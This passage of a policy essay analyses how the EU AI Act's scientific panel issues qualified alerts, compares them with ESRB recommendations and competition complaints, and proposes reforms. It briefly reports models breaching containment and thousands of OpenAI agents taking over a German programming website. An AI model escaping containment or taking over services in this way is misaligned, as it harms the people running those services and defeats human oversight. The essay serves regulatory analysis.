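EU law gives some outside warnings more weight. After the financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which is separate from the AI Act's Board, to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Under Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, it can issue warnings and recommendations for action to the EU, governments or supervisors.

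The recipient of an ESRB recommendation must either act on it or justify not doing so, and must report its response to the ESRB, the Parliament and the Council. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. The ESRB can also publish a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, after which the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to discuss a failure to comply. The recipient is not bound to follow the recommendation, so the system relies on the discomfort of having to defend inaction to politicians.

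The AI panel could not simply copy "act or explain", because that rule applies to the ESRB's recommendations, not its warnings, and a qualified alert is closer to a warning. An alert describes a model and the reasons for suspicion, and the panel does not have to request any action. To make the Commission explain itself properly, the panel would need to recommend a specific action, such as designating Larch within three months.

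The ESRB is also better placed to be blunt. Most of its voting members are heads of national central banks and EU authorities, and a government that receives a recommendation has no say in whether other countries' governors are reappointed.

### The reasons owed to a competition complainant

Competition law is a closer comparison, because there too the Commission is the enforcer and receives evidence from outsiders. The leading case is *Automec v Commission* (case T-24/90, 1992), usually called *Automec II*. BMW's Italian subsidiary had ended its contract with Automec, a car dealer, and Automec then asked the Commission to order BMW to resume supplies. The Commission declined, partly because an Italian court was already dealing with the dispute.

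The EU court upheld the refusal, accepting that the Commission may set priorities and does not have to investigate every complaint. But the Commission must carefully examine the facts and legal points the complainant raises and, if it rejects the complaint, give reasons that judges can check. Later case law added that a complainant who has commented on the Commission's provisional view is entitled to a final decision. If the Commission never makes one, the complainant can sue for failure to act.

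These rights rest on procedural rules for competition complaints, and the AI Act has no equivalent for alerts. The reasoning in the case still applies, and in one respect it is stronger for AI models. The Commission could send Automec to a national court that had the power to help, but only the Commission can designate a model, so a person it turns away cannot seek designation elsewhere.

| | Qualified alert | ESRB recommendation | Competition complaint |
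|---|---|---|---|
| Must the recipient do what the sender wants? | No | No | No |
| Must it explain a refusal? | No express duty | Yes | Yes |
| Who learns of the refusal? | The panel | The ESRB, the Parliament and the Council | The complainant |
| Can the sender challenge it in court? | Almost certainly not | No | Yes |

Neither model takes away the recipient's freedom to decide. They both make a refusal cost an explanation, which the alert procedure does not.

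### What happened between July 2025 and November 2026

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before it could investigate or fine providers. The legal basis for this was doubtful because Article 90 did not apply until August 2026, although other articles that mention alerts already applied.

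The plan failed because the Commission appointed the panel too late. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. For ten of the twelve months that the alerts were supposed to cover, nobody could have sent one. Because the panel cannot act until the Commission appoints it, the same gap could open in 2028 if the next selection runs late.

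During that year the Commission relied on cooperation. According to EUbusiness, it had promised to work closely with providers, especially those that signed the code of practice. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026).

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, soon after gaining its powers, though reports differ on how many. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. In an interview with TVN24 (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), Virkkunen said about ten companies received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and training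 data.

These figures are consistent if both are rounded. Mondaq's count of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone is not consistent with them, and Mondaq probably gives the total for both groups as the count for one. Its date of 29 August must also be wrong for at least some of the requests, because Borak reported them on 26 August.

The Office handled the loss-of-control incidents more slowly. On 31 July, after briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic, officials said they would consider whether to follow up "more formally", according to Reuters. In September AFP reported that the Commission was looking into another case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German programming website and left about 18,000 messages.

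Virkkunen called the panel's special meeting for 9 October. Members discussed the incidents, how far people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported soon afterwards that the Office had already sent the two companies requests on the panel's advice. The subjects it listed (safety, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of the August requests, so it may be describing those requests instead. According to ECO, Virkkunen dated the specific questions about the incidents to Friday 6 November.

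That was 14 weeks after the officials had spoken of a formal follow-up and four weeks after the panel met. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, but the Commission was also under pressure from the press and events. In its account of the panel's 23 November meeting, the Commission credits the panel with contributing questions. The companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

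Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the Act's rules to models in testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the Commission keeps to that position, the panel could issue a risk alert about an escaped model that its developer had never released. The remark does not bind courts, and the companies may well contest it.

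### Advice in place of alerts

The Commission does not look inactive on this record, at least about the incidents that drew press coverage. The panel influenced a formal request without drafting an alert, gathering 31 votes for it or waiting for the Office to process it. Members who care about results could reasonably question whether an Article 90 alert is worth the effort.

They are probably right about the incidents. An alert in August might have led to the specific questions sooner, since the Office would have had to decide within weeks whether to launch a measure. By November, an alert would only have drawn the Office's attention to something it was already examining.

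The panel can't count on the same success in a case the Office would rather leave alone. Its questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic because Virkkunen had convened the meeting and the Office had decided to write to the companies. In November the Office asked members to suggest topics for future work, "for discussion with the AI Office". If a member proposes Larch and officials reply that they have no time for it, the exchange produces no vote or deadline, and outsiders will never see which topics the Office dropped.

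Informal advice and formal alerts can also support each other, because officials have a reason to take a suggestion seriously if they know the panel might issue an alert. The threat has to be credible, though, and it will gradually become less so if the panel never votes on an alert. Members may also grow attached to their access, and people tend to be reluctant to accuse officials of neglect when those officials consult them every few weeks.

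The evidence so far can't show whether advice is making alerts unnecessary or replacing alerts that are needed, because either would result in meetings and no alerts. The difference will become clear when the panel raises a model that the Office does not want to pursue. Advice will have been a sensible first step if members then vote on an alert, and a substitute for alerts if they let the matter drop.

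### The case for leaving the Commission free

There are good reasons not to let an alert dictate what the Commission does. If it did, 31 experts whom no voter or parliament can remove could direct the EU's only regulator of these models. They would usually have seen less evidence than the Commission, and their mandate does not require them to weigh a case against the AI Office's other cases.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission in July to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office worked on enforcement. She concluded that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. An enforceable duty to act on every alert could divert them from that work to whichever model had most recently done well on a benchmark.

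Secrecy can also be useful, because a provider that knows the Office is investigating can tidy its records, and a public alert can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. The Commission also prefers what an official described to Soares as a "constructive dialogue", which may get information from companies faster than formal steps do. The large providers' reluctance before August 2026 is some evidence against this, though the Office had no power to compel them then.

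These arguments are strong against a duty to act but much weaker against a duty to explain, since an explanation leaves the Office free to decide and can be given to the panel in confidence. Explaining would also take little staff time. If two officials each spent two weeks on every reply, ten alerts a year would take 40 working weeks, or about one employee's year. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the Office in the 2027 budget.

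A Commission that holds back for political reasons is the harder problem, and the risk is real. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital competition rules, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay heavily. Most of the leading model providers are also American. The Commission can use its discretion to set sensible priorities or to hide that it has backed down, and outsiders can't tell which has happened unless it gives reasons.

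### Proposals for change

Much of the debate about reform concerns capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group in November 2026, calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes a proposal by a commentator named Farrell to strengthen the scientific panel and outside evaluations, after the UK's AI Security Institute had published tests of a powerful new model within six days.

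More staff would help if the Commission is overworked, but would do little if it is unwilling to act. In that case, the transparency proposals matter more. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to publish anonymised alerts with a summary of the Office's decision is still the most complete of these, and would address the worst weakness in the present rules.

The Commission could make several smaller changes without reopening the AI Act:

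- give the panel written reasons, in confidence, when the Office closes an alert;
- tell the Board about closed alerts, as the Office already must about refused document requests;
- publish the number of alerts each year and how many led to a measure;
- appoint members for one longer term that the Commission cannot renew.

Each needs an amendment to the Implementing Regulation, which has to go through a committee of member-state representatives. This step is an obstacle, but it may also help, because the states used the same procedure to win their national quotas and have an obvious interest in hearing about alerts that the Commission has closed.

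In the meantime, the panel could amend its rules of procedure to require an annual count of its alerts, though the Secretariat would have to agree. It could also routinely publish an opinion before resorting to an alert, so that the public would at least know what the panel had advised.
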